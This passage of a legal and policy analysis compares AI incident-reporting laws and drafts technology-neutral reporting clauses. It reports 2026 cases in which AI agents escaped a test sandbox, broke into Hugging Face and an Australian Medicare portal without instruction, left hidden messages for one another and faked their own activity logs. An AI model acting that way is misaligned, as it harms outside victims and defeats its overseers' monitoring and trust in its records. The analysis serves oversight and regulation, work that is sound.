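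California and New York also have a gap in enforcement. Both require all frontier developers to report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties under these laws for failing to report.

The EU AI Act sets a lower bar for harm, since a single death is enough. Its definition of a "serious incident", which Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* summarises, covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. But the definition still covers only harms, so its wording excludes the theft of a model that nobody has yet misused.

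In 2025 the European Commission filled that gap with guidelines that treat a serious cybersecurity breach involving a general-purpose model, including the copying of its weights, as a serious incident. The Code's five-day deadline applies to such breaches, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that cyberattacks also count as serious incidents. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a developer that has not signed the Code could argue that they go beyond the Act's definition. A legislature that wants thefts of model weights reported should include them in the statute.

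It is also unclear how far the EU duty covers models that are never released. Recital 115 of the AI Act refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that an accident during training counts. But the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, so a company that keeps a model in-house could argue that it has no duty to report incidents involving that model.

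### Harm, events and information

A legislature can require a company to report when harm has happened, when a listed event has happened, or when the company has information that points to a danger. An American employer, for example, must report a worker's death to the workplace safety regulator within eight hours. A harm trigger like this is easy to apply and produces few reports, but the report comes too late to prevent that harm. A list of events can prompt reports earlier if the drafter has thought of the right events. An information trigger can catch dangers that nobody thought of, but the company has to judge when its information is serious enough to report, and it may prefer to decide that it isn't.

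General laws offer good models for the last two.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach notification laws | The business that owns or licenses personal data | Event: someone takes the data without authority | Varies by state |
| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure, once its rule takes effect | The covered organisation that suffers the attack | Event: a substantial cyber incident, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms |
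| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Event: an incident that severely disrupts their services or considerably damages others, or could | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report in a month |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products | Event: attackers exploit a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, then a final report |
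| US Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers of consumer products | Information: the product may have a dangerous defect or create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Makers, processors and distributors of chemicals | Information: a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment | Usually 30 days; at once in an emergency |

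California's breach notification law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003, and every state now has one. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* compares the Illinois duty with these laws because both set short deadlines and specify what to disclose. But California requires a business to notify people once someone has taken their unencrypted data, even if nobody has misused it, whereas the frontier AI laws don't require a company to report stolen weights until someone is hurt.

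The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022 but still imposes no duty on private companies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The draft final rule is not public, so nobody outside government knows exactly who it will cover. Because the duty on companies hasn't started, CIRCIA doesn't support lawyers' claims that existing law already requires reports on AI incidents.

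NIS2 is already broader in one useful way, because it covers incidents that have caused or are "capable of" causing severe disruption or considerable damage. It also defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised a network or its data but did not. Organisations may report near misses voluntarily.

### Who reports when the software is the attacker

Most cyber laws put the reporting duty on the organisation that the attacker broke into. CIRCIA applies to a covered organisation that "experiences" an incident, and Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) describes it as covering a broad range of owners and operators in 16 infrastructure sectors. Breach notification laws apply to the business whose data someone took, and NIS2 applies to the organisation whose services suffered. This makes sense when the attacker is a criminal, who won't report the incident.

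A reporting duty written for victims works badly when the attacker is a company's own software. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a laboratory's test network and breaks into a hospital. The hospital may have to report the break-in, but it sees only an intruder with stolen passwords and may never learn that the intruder was a model. The laboratory has the logs, the instructions it gave the agent and the agent's written reasoning, but the duty does not require it to report if its own systems suffered no significant damage.

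The same laws cover weight theft better, because the developer is then the victim. A frontier developer might fall within CIRCIA's information technology sector, and under the 2024 proposal a substantial loss of confidentiality would be reportable even if the thief never used the copy. In the EU, NIS2 could also make the theft reportable if the developer counts as a cloud provider or belongs to another listed sector, though the theft would have to significantly affect the developer's services.

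The Cyber Resilience Act is the exception among these laws. Its reporting duties for manufacturers began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other provisions, and they cover products already on the market. If attackers use a hidden instruction on a web page to take over an AI coding tool, the tool's maker may have to report the flaw within 24 hours. But the Act is aimed at product flaws that attackers exploit, and a model that attacks a stranger's network may have no such flaw. The Act also covers only products on the market, which excludes unreleased models and much of the software that people use only through a website.

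### A clause triggered by information

The two American product laws in the table use nearly the same trigger. A company must report when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product is dangerous, even if the information is inconclusive and nobody has been hurt. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in civil penalties to settle allegations that included failing to report a 1981 finding, from blood samples, that the chemical PFOA had passed from a worker to her unborn child. That allegation did not depend on proof that the chemical had harmed the baby.

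Neither law covers a frontier model well. The chemicals law covers chemicals, and the consumer law covers "articles" for people to use at home or in recreation, a description that fits a treadmill better than a chatbot and does not fit a model that only the developer's staff can use. But a drafter can take their trigger and attach it to any product, with California's thresholds for scale:

> (1) Anyone who develops, makes or supplies a product in the course of a business must inform the regulator if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product presents a substantial risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
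>
> (2) This applies whether or not anyone has suffered harm, and whether or not they have supplied the product to anyone.
>
> (3) They must send a short notice within 72 hours of obtaining the information and a full account within 30 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must also alert the emergency services within 24 hours.
>
> (4) They need not report information that they know the regulator already has.

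Paragraph (4), a version of which appears in both American laws, excludes most ordinary products. A lorry can kill more than 50 people if someone drives it into a crowd, but regulators already know that, so its maker has nothing new to report. The reporting duty is easier to limit in this way because one report of a danger is enough, whereas the testing clause needed an awkward comparison with rival products to get the same result.

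Suppose a laboratory discovers that an employee has copied the weights of its newest model to a private server abroad, and nobody seems to have used the copy. The three state laws require no report. Under the neutral clause, whether the laboratory must report depends on what it knows about the model. If its tests without safeguards showed that the model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, the theft creates a substantial risk, because the thief will run the model without the filters that had contained the danger. The laboratory must then send its notice within 72 hours. If it never ran those tests, it can argue that it has no information to report.

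Laws on dangerous germs and toxins avoid the argument by listing theft as an event. An American laboratory that discovers the theft or loss of an organism on the official list must notify the authorities immediately, even if it later recovers the sample. A regulator has already decided that those organisms are dangerous, and no such list of AI models exists. The drafter can instead make the company show that the thing it lost is harmless:

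> (5) Anyone who discovers the theft or unauthorised copying of their product, or of the data needed to reproduce it, must report it unless they have good grounds to believe that what was taken or copied would be no more help in causing harm on that scale than products already on general sale.

Under this paragraph, a bakery would not have to report a stolen recipe, nor a haulage company a stolen lorry. The duty would cover the theft of some software as well as model weights. A regulator would also want to know about thefts like the one disclosed in 2025 by F5, whose equipment manages network traffic for many large companies. Attackers had stolen source code and details of flaws F5 had not yet fixed.

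**A near miss in internal testing.** Suppose researchers are testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model on a closed network. The model finds a forgotten connection and reaches the company's payroll server, and an engineer cuts it off after twenty minutes. Under the state laws, this could only be the fourth kind of incident, which requires that the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The case is weaker than the one Arnold and Llerena examined, in which OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They doubted that even that real attack on an outside company met all the conditions.

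Paragraph (1) has much the same weakness. The company can fairly say that reaching a payroll server does not support the conclusion that the model could kill 50 people. What the incident does show is that the closed network wasn't closed, and the company may be relying on that same network to contain something worse. Britain's rules on workplace accidents have long dealt with this by requiring employers to report certain "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of a crane, even if it falls on nobody. The neutral equivalent is a duty to report failed safeguards:

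> (6) They must also report the failure of any safeguard they rely on to prevent harm on that scale. If a failure had no effect outside the business, they may report it in a quarterly summary.

The laboratory would then have to describe the escape in its next summary. Three months is slow if other laboratories run their tests on similar networks, but it is much better than no report.

Suppose an update to a chatbot app shows some users the wrong time zone. No paragraph of the clause applies to this routine bug, so the company can fix it without telling anyone, which is the right result. If the bug had stopped the company from recording its agents' actions over a weekend, it would count as a failed safeguard and the company would have to report it.

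Software that runs half the world's offices is harder. Microsoft fixed roughly a thousand security flaws in its products in 2024. Some of those flaws could plausibly let an attacker do a billion dollars of damage. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, cost about $10 billion by the US government's estimate. Read literally, paragraph (1) would have Microsoft reporting serious flaws all year round, including ones that no attacker had found. The Cyber Resilience Act limits its duty to flaws that someone is exploiting, and the clause needs the same limit:

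> (7) A maker of software need not report a security flaw under paragraph (1) until there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it.

The drafter has now had to name a technology, software, to exempt part of it. The exemption relieves AI developers of little, because a model's ability to help design a virus is not a security flaw. But it leaves unclear whether a new way of getting past a model's refusals counts as an exploited flaw or as a failed safeguard under paragraph (6).

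### Too many reports and too few

A main objection from companies and trade groups to the CIRCIA proposal was that its definition of an incident would "flood CISA with low-impact reporting", according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA estimated in 2024 that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and produce about 210,000 reports by 2033.

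Banking shows the worry can be justified. American financial firms must report transactions they suspect involve crime, and in the 2023 fiscal year they filed about 4.6 million such reports, more than any agency can read closely. Banks lose very little by filing too many reports but may be fined heavily for missing one.

But banks are reporting on their customers, and companies have been much slower to report on themselves. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency offered limited penalties to chemical companies that searched their files for studies they should have submitted under section 8(e). The companies turned in more than 10,000, after years in which the vague standard had brought the agency too few reports. Frontier developers would also be reporting on their own products, so under-reporting is probably the bigger danger.

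The number of developers also matters. If ten frontier developers each sent a notice every week, an office would receive 520 a year, which a small expert staff could read. The neutral clause would apply to every business in the country and bring in far more notices, most of them unrelated to AI. This would burden the regulator, but a government could manage the load by sending each industry's reports to a different office.

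Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should depend on whether information would change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Good candidates are surprising events, evidence of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control should be reportable even if nobody was hurt. Deception by a model should be enough to require a report, but it should not be necessary. They accept that this broader trigger means more reports and try to make each one easy to file. They would keep the narrow definitions in current laws for more burdensome disclosures.

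Most of this would work without naming AI, and paragraphs (5) and (6) follow it closely. But their general test is harder to enforce than the wording of the two American product laws. A company knows what its own information suggests about its product but not what the government already understands, so it cannot easily tell what would change the government's mind. Arnold and Llerena would address this by giving an agency narrow power to refine the categories. The agency could also remove an event from the list once it had become routine, which a fixed statute cannot do.

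### Confidentiality

A company that expects its report to appear in the press will be tempted to write as little as it can. California and New York therefore exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page offers developers and members of the public a confidential portal for filing them. The public will see only yearly reports of anonymised, combined information, which California must produce from 2027 and New York from 2028. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may still be able to guess which one an incident involved, especially if it was the only incident that year.

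The state laws keep incident reports from the public, but they do not stop a victim's lawyer from demanding a copy in a lawsuit, and a report that describes a failed safeguard would be useful evidence. CIRCIA's protections are stronger. It bars lawsuits based on the filing of a report and keeps the reports out of evidence, but leaves companies liable for the incident itself. Similarly, under NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. A neutral clause should copy CIRCIA's protections. Victims would lose little, because they could still obtain the company's underlying logs and test results.

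Confidentiality rules can also restrict sharing within government too much. California lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but restricts reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena think such limits defeat the purpose, since information about unreleased models is the most likely to matter for national security and is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". New York allows its office to share both types of report with other government bodies.

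### When an assessment creates the duty to report

If a company has to report only what it knows, it has an incentive not to find out. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing something the company must report, and reporting it would cost $50 million in delay and extra scrutiny. The expected cost of the evaluation is then $12 million, so the company may skip it.

California's law has a version of this problem. The summaries that large developers send the state cover "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, but the statute sets no minimum for the assessments themselves, so a developer that does fewer and shallower ones has less to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do weaker assessments if an assessment triggers reporting and the law does not say how good it must be.

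Their main remedy is a set of minimum requirements, which the testing clause would supply. They also favour reports at regular intervals. METR and others have argued for these because developers then don't have to rush an assessment just before a release. A company that must report every quarter, whatever it has found, also draws less attention when it reports a problem. They would also let companies combine and anonymise reports, so that finding a problem does not single a company out. Anonymity suits minor failures better than serious ones, because officials who learn of a stolen model need to know whose it was.

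Consumer product law offers another remedy. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decides whether a company should have reported, it considers what a reasonable company in the same position would have known, including what it would have learned by investigating complaints with proper care. The neutral clause could do the same if paragraph (1) covered information that a company obtains "or would have obtained with reasonable care". Those words would stop a developer from ignoring warnings in its own logs. Like negligence law, they would help less with dangers that only a test nobody ran would have revealed.

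### What a report should contain, and who should read it

A one-paragraph summary of an incident gives officials very little basis for judging how worried to be. After the July breach, Arnold and Llerena asked mostly about the circumstances. They wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the researchers had given the agents, and how the agents differed from the versions on sale. They also asked how long the developer took to notice, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, how quickly it warned the victim, and when it planned to start testing again.

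Nearly all of these questions could also be asked about a chemical leak or a runaway train. A neutral clause could require a company to explain how an incident happened, how it found out, whether there were earlier signs and what it will change. Only the questions about instructions, incentives and model versions need a regulator who knows AI. An agency can add those to its own form, as the Commission did when it published a template for serious incidents involving general-purpose models in November 2025.

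Answers take time to collect, so Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a bare notice first if a full report would distract it from containing the damage. They would keep rapid deadlines for the few incidents that need an urgent response from the police or other authorities. Paragraph (3) also puts the notice before the full report, although its 30 days may be too short for an incident that is still going on. Arnold and Llerena also want officials to have the power to investigate, because nobody can predict every question a serious incident will raise.

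Technology-neutral wording works least well for specifying who receives the reports. The Consumer Product Safety Commission knows how to handle a report about a treadmill, and the Environmental Protection Agency can judge a toxicity study. But the United States has no federal regulator for AI models, so a general clause would have to name an agency that lacks the expertise or leave the choice to the government. Arnold and Llerena propose that states pass their reports to federal officials and that the US government share information with close allies. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that sign confidentiality agreements. If an American company had to report an incident in Europe, an American agency could learn about it that way.

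## Which laws reached the AI agent breaches of 2026

In mid-2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face and, separately, into an Australian government statistics portal. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. The breaches are a good test of reporting laws because in both cases the developer held the records that explained what had happened.

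### The Hugging Face breach

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Researchers had confined the models to a closed network and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so that the test would show everything the models could do. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers to download. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, dates the escape to 9 July and the intrusion to two days later. The agents carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days, apparently to get the answers to the test.

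An independent investigation by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research found that the agents left hidden messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It also found that about 1,200 agents discovered the message board and 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face detected the intruder and shut it out on its own, then announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose software was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it was still unclear that week whether the agents had taken any customer data. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

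The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Meta also disclosed a breach. The fullest public account, which METR and Redwood published in late August, leaves out most of what a regulator would ask. It covers only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

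### The Medicare breach

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, manages data on more than 27 million people (VicNews, *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?*, 2026). The OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics about the scheme, not the patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

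Early on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it got into the Services Australia portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs.

OpenAI notified Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing its public tip-off address. Staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an investigation on 24 September, according to White in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*.

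The harm seems to have been small. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or personal information. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, adds that the agent reached three other systems in June.

### Both events under each law

The table applies eight laws to the two breaches. Four of them put the duty to report on the organisation that was broken into, not on OpenAI.

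| Law | Who must report, and by when | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | No, according to that office; uncertain, according to Arnold and Llerena | Almost certainly no, since nobody was hurt and there is no public sign of deception |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developer, within 72 hours | Not in force until 1 January 2027; its definition matches California's | The same |
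| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Provider, to the European Commission; within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | Possibly | Doubtful, because the harm was small and outside the EU |
| US state breach notification laws | The organisation that lost personal data, to the people affected; within 30 days in California | Only Hugging Face, and only if the agents took personal data | No |
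| CIRCIA, on US critical infrastructure | The organisation that suffered the attack, within 72 hours | Rule not in force; might cover Hugging Face | No |
| Australia's Privacy Act | The organisation that holds the data, as soon as practicable once it concludes that serious harm is likely | Only if the agents took Australians' personal data | No, if OpenAI is right that the agent reached no personal information |
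| Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Operator of a listed asset, within 12 or 72 hours depending on the impact | No | Probably no, since a statistics portal is unlikely to be a listed asset |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Nobody; the Act punishes hacking | Liability depends on proof of intent | The same, with weaker evidence of intent |

Apart from SB 53, only the EU rules may have required OpenAI itself to report. OpenAI has signed the Code, which counts a serious cyberattack involving a signatory's model as a reportable breach, but the Commission could not yet enforce the reporting duty in July. The AI Act defines a serious incident more narrowly, and the duty may not cover unreleased models. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, seems to have been on sale by July, but a more capable unreleased model was also involved. The Commission keeps such reports confidential,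 so the public would not necessarily know if OpenAI had sent one.

### Why California's AI law did not apply

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require injury or mass harm, so only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, could cover the Hugging Face breach. In July, Arnold and Llerena questioned whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Nothing public showed that the agents had tried to hide, and they might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The fourth category also excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena thought this exclusion arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED, however, reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording supports Arnold and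 Llerena, because it excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behavior".

The hardest element to meet was a materially increased catastrophic risk. The breach caused limited financial loss and no injury, far below the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena added that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious, so greater hacking skill alone could hardly be enough to meet this element.

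The later METR findings considerably strengthen the case that the agents used deception, because agents that fake their own logs are getting round their developer's monitoring by deception on any ordinary meaning of the words. The findings are weaker evidence of an increased catastrophic risk, because a regulator would still have to connect hidden messages and a stolen test answer to a risk of mass death.

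At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That limit is sensible, since the duty might otherwise cover every phishing email an AI company receives. But it is a weaker reason for leaving out the Hugging Face breach, where the AI company's own models carried out the attack. A narrow category for attacks by a developer's own models would have covered this breach without adding many reports.

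Officials might still learn something from the summaries OpenAI must send them about the risks of using its models internally. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

California could have had a lower reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier written SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Its reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the critical failure of a developer's controls, and it did not require deception or injury. However, the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and OpenAI could have disputed that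 much as it could under SB 53. The bill's requirements for yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down might have mattered more than its reporting rule.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of agent hacks 18 days earlier.

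A Business Insider writer suggested that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for restraint. OpenAI's proposal is still better worded than the current law. It requires no injury, deception or forecast of a catastrophe, and it would cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare portal breaches. Its definition of the act that triggers the duty doesn't mention AI, so it would read the same in a law on any software. OpenAI put the AI content in the list of who must comply.

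### When the victim has the duty to report

The general reporting laws in the table fail for a different reason. Breach notification laws, CIRCIA and the two Australian laws require the organisation that suffered the intrusion to report it, but at least three of the five victims could not have met any deadline because they did not know they had been breached. The five were Hugging Face, Services Australia and the three organisations in the Anthropic cases. Two of those three had noticed nothing, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email.

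Those laws also mostly protect particular kinds of information or infrastructure. Australia's Privacy Act requires notice when unauthorised access to personal information is likely to cause serious harm, so it does not cover non-public program files or aggregated statistics, however an intruder obtains them. The infrastructure law protects assets such as power grids and large hospitals, and its deadlines run from when the operator becomes aware of an incident. Even if that law had covered the statistics portal, the 12-hour or 72-hour period would have started in September.

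Mentioning AI in any of these laws would not have helped. A breach notification statute that covered intrusions "by a person or an AI agent" would still have put the duty to notify on Hugging Face or Services Australia.

### Hacking law and the problem of intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, dates from 1986 and does not mention AI. Among other things, it forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation to obtain information, and it lets victims sue for certain losses. It does not require anyone to report breaches, but the threat of prosecution might give a developer reason to control its agents.

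Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains how the law firm expects the Act to apply to agents. If a user tells an agent to break into a system, the agent is a tool, and the user is as guilty as any other hacker. If the user gives vague instructions to an agent known to be good at hacking, a court may ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to count as knowing. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a person who deliberately avoids learning the facts may also count as knowing them. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, criminal intent becomes much harder to prove. No criminal case had tested the question when the firm wrote in July.

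Hugging Face looks like the last of these situations, but the firm's analysis assumes that nothing similar had happened before. OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May, and Reuters has since reported that OpenAI's agents took over a German website that month. If an earlier warning reached the right people, a prosecutor could use it to argue that the July breach was not a surprise. That would show carelessness more easily than intent, because someone can know that agents sometimes escape without wanting them to enter a particular company's computers.

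Cohen and colleagues point to a part of the Act that punishes a person who intentionally gets into a protected computer without permission and, by doing so, "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a strong hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world could be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended it.

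Their precedents leave the same gap because both involved deliberate access. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread through university, government and military computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter other people's machines, even though he had not meant to cause damage. In the other case, a carmaker had deliberately sent an update to its customers' cars. A federal appeals court held in August 2026 that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the Act, so a prosecutor would still have to find a person who intended the access.

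The Act's wording fits the Medicare breach less well. The agent was researching medical spending and had no instruction to hack anything, although it lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which someone uses AI to access computers illegally, but an order cannot change what the Act requires.

The intent requirement is a sound rule for a crime that can send people to prison, but it means that a neutrally worded law assumed a human intruder. Nobody needed to notice that assumption until software started choosing its own targets.

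### Australia's change of policy

Australia had recently decided to rely on general laws of this kind. In 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing and human oversight, but it dropped them in its National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, reported that businesses had wanted this outcome. Ministers would instead rely on existing, largely technology-neutral laws, and a new AI Safety Institute would watch for gaps.

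The policy had support from the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which had recommended a pause in August 2025 until reviews showed where existing law fell short. Ed Husic, the former industry minister who had proposed the guardrails, wanted a single AI act for the whole economy instead. Niusha Shafiabady, a computer scientist at the Australian Catholic University, said the plan left critical gaps in accountability and democratic oversight.

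A Senate committee had called for dedicated legislation. In its April 2026 response, the Australian Government (2026) restated its policy that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks".

By July the Australian government had begun to change direction. The Prime Minister's media release *AI in Australia's interests* announced national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI would draft them, with legislation expected in early 2027. The early emphasis was on energy use by data centres and payment for creative workers. The Medicare breach cannot have caused this first change, because OpenAI had not yet told the government about it. The breach later brought incident reporting and model safety into the plans.

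On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September. The third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend. The fourth suggests protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. This protection would be modelled on Australia's "limited use" rule for cyberattacks, which restricts how agencies may use what a victim tells them, so that victims can ask for help without supplying evidence for a penalty.

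Ministers went further than the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify the government quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* quotes Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, as wanting reports "immediately". The legislation is due in 2027, and the government has not yet set a threshold or a deadline.

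The government at first withheld the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. It has since published the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The review calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate but describes the company's later engagement as constructive. It also concludes that the government's procedures for cyber incidents work well for malicious activity but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

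The review's eighth recommendation is to consider a criminal offence for a company that develops a model which "engages in harmful conduct" and that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia's existing offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised, which raises the same obstacle as the American Act. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

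That offence would name AI, but Australia already has a general version of the idea. Since 2024, a company has been guilty of an offence if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone in charge intended the bribe. A similar technology-neutral offence could cover any business whose product or system does something that would be a computer crime if a person did it on purpose.

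### Separating neutrality from the threshold

California's law did not apply to the same company's agents a few weeks after the Medicare breach, so the breach is weak evidence that Australia's neutral laws failed and that it needed a law like California's. Changing one feature of each law while keeping the rest the same helps show which drafting choice was at fault.

The fault in California's SB 53 was its harm threshold, not its focus on frontier models. The law would still have missed both breaches if it had covered every product but kept its requirements of injury or catastrophic risk. It would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach if legislators had only dropped the injury requirement from its loss-of-control category. They chose the threshold as a compromise after a broader bill was vetoed, and could make the same compromise in a technology-neutral statute.

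The general laws failed on who had to report and on intent, and fixing either would not require defining AI. Neutrality was still partly to blame, because laws written without AI in mind keep the assumptions of their time. Breach notification laws are based on the assumption that the victim is the best source of information, and hacking laws on the assumption that intrusions are deliberate. A legislature that relies on old general laws has to look for such assumptions, and Australia had not finished doing so when the agent entered the portal.

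The clause on failed safeguards in the previous section would have covered Hugging Face, where a closed network failed with effects outside the company. It might have missed the Medicare breach, where the agent apparently had ordinary access to the web. A better rule for both resembles the duty of a driver who hits a parked car to leave a name and number:

> (1) A business that discovers that a system it operates has got past another person's security controls without permission must tell that person within 72 hours, by a route likely to reach someone who can act on it. (2) It must tell the regulator at the same time, and say what the system obtained or changed. (3) It must keep records of what its systems do, and review them with reasonable care, so that it can discover such events.

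OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so paragraph (1) would have required a notice by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email. An inbox for public tip-offs might not satisfy the last part of the sentence. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had broken in, but it would have learned from a notice who it was and what the agents were trying to do.

The clause needs an exception for a business whose own computers are under an intruder's control. A dentist's office whose hacked machine is attacking strangers cannot know whom to warn. A company that collects prices from websites by defeating their login pages is a harder case, because it will say it had permission or needed none, and it is unlikely to report itself when the report could be evidence against it. Protection like the limited use rule would help with accidental intrusions but should not extend to deliberate ones.

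OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, and that delay is harder to shorten. A duty that starts with discovery doesn't make developers look for breaches, so paragraph (3) requires review. "Reasonable care" doesn't specify how many of billions of test runs a developer must check, or how soon. OpenAI's proposal to make developers monitor models in training is more direct. A regulator could set the interval in a rule for AI developers while the statute stays general.

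## Writing the duty to protect model weights

Hugging Face ended the July breach by shutting the agents out, but shutting out a thief who has already copied a model's weights does not stop them from using the model, because they can run the copy without the developer's help. Weight theft therefore differs from most data theft, and a general security law may not account for the difference.

### What a thief gets

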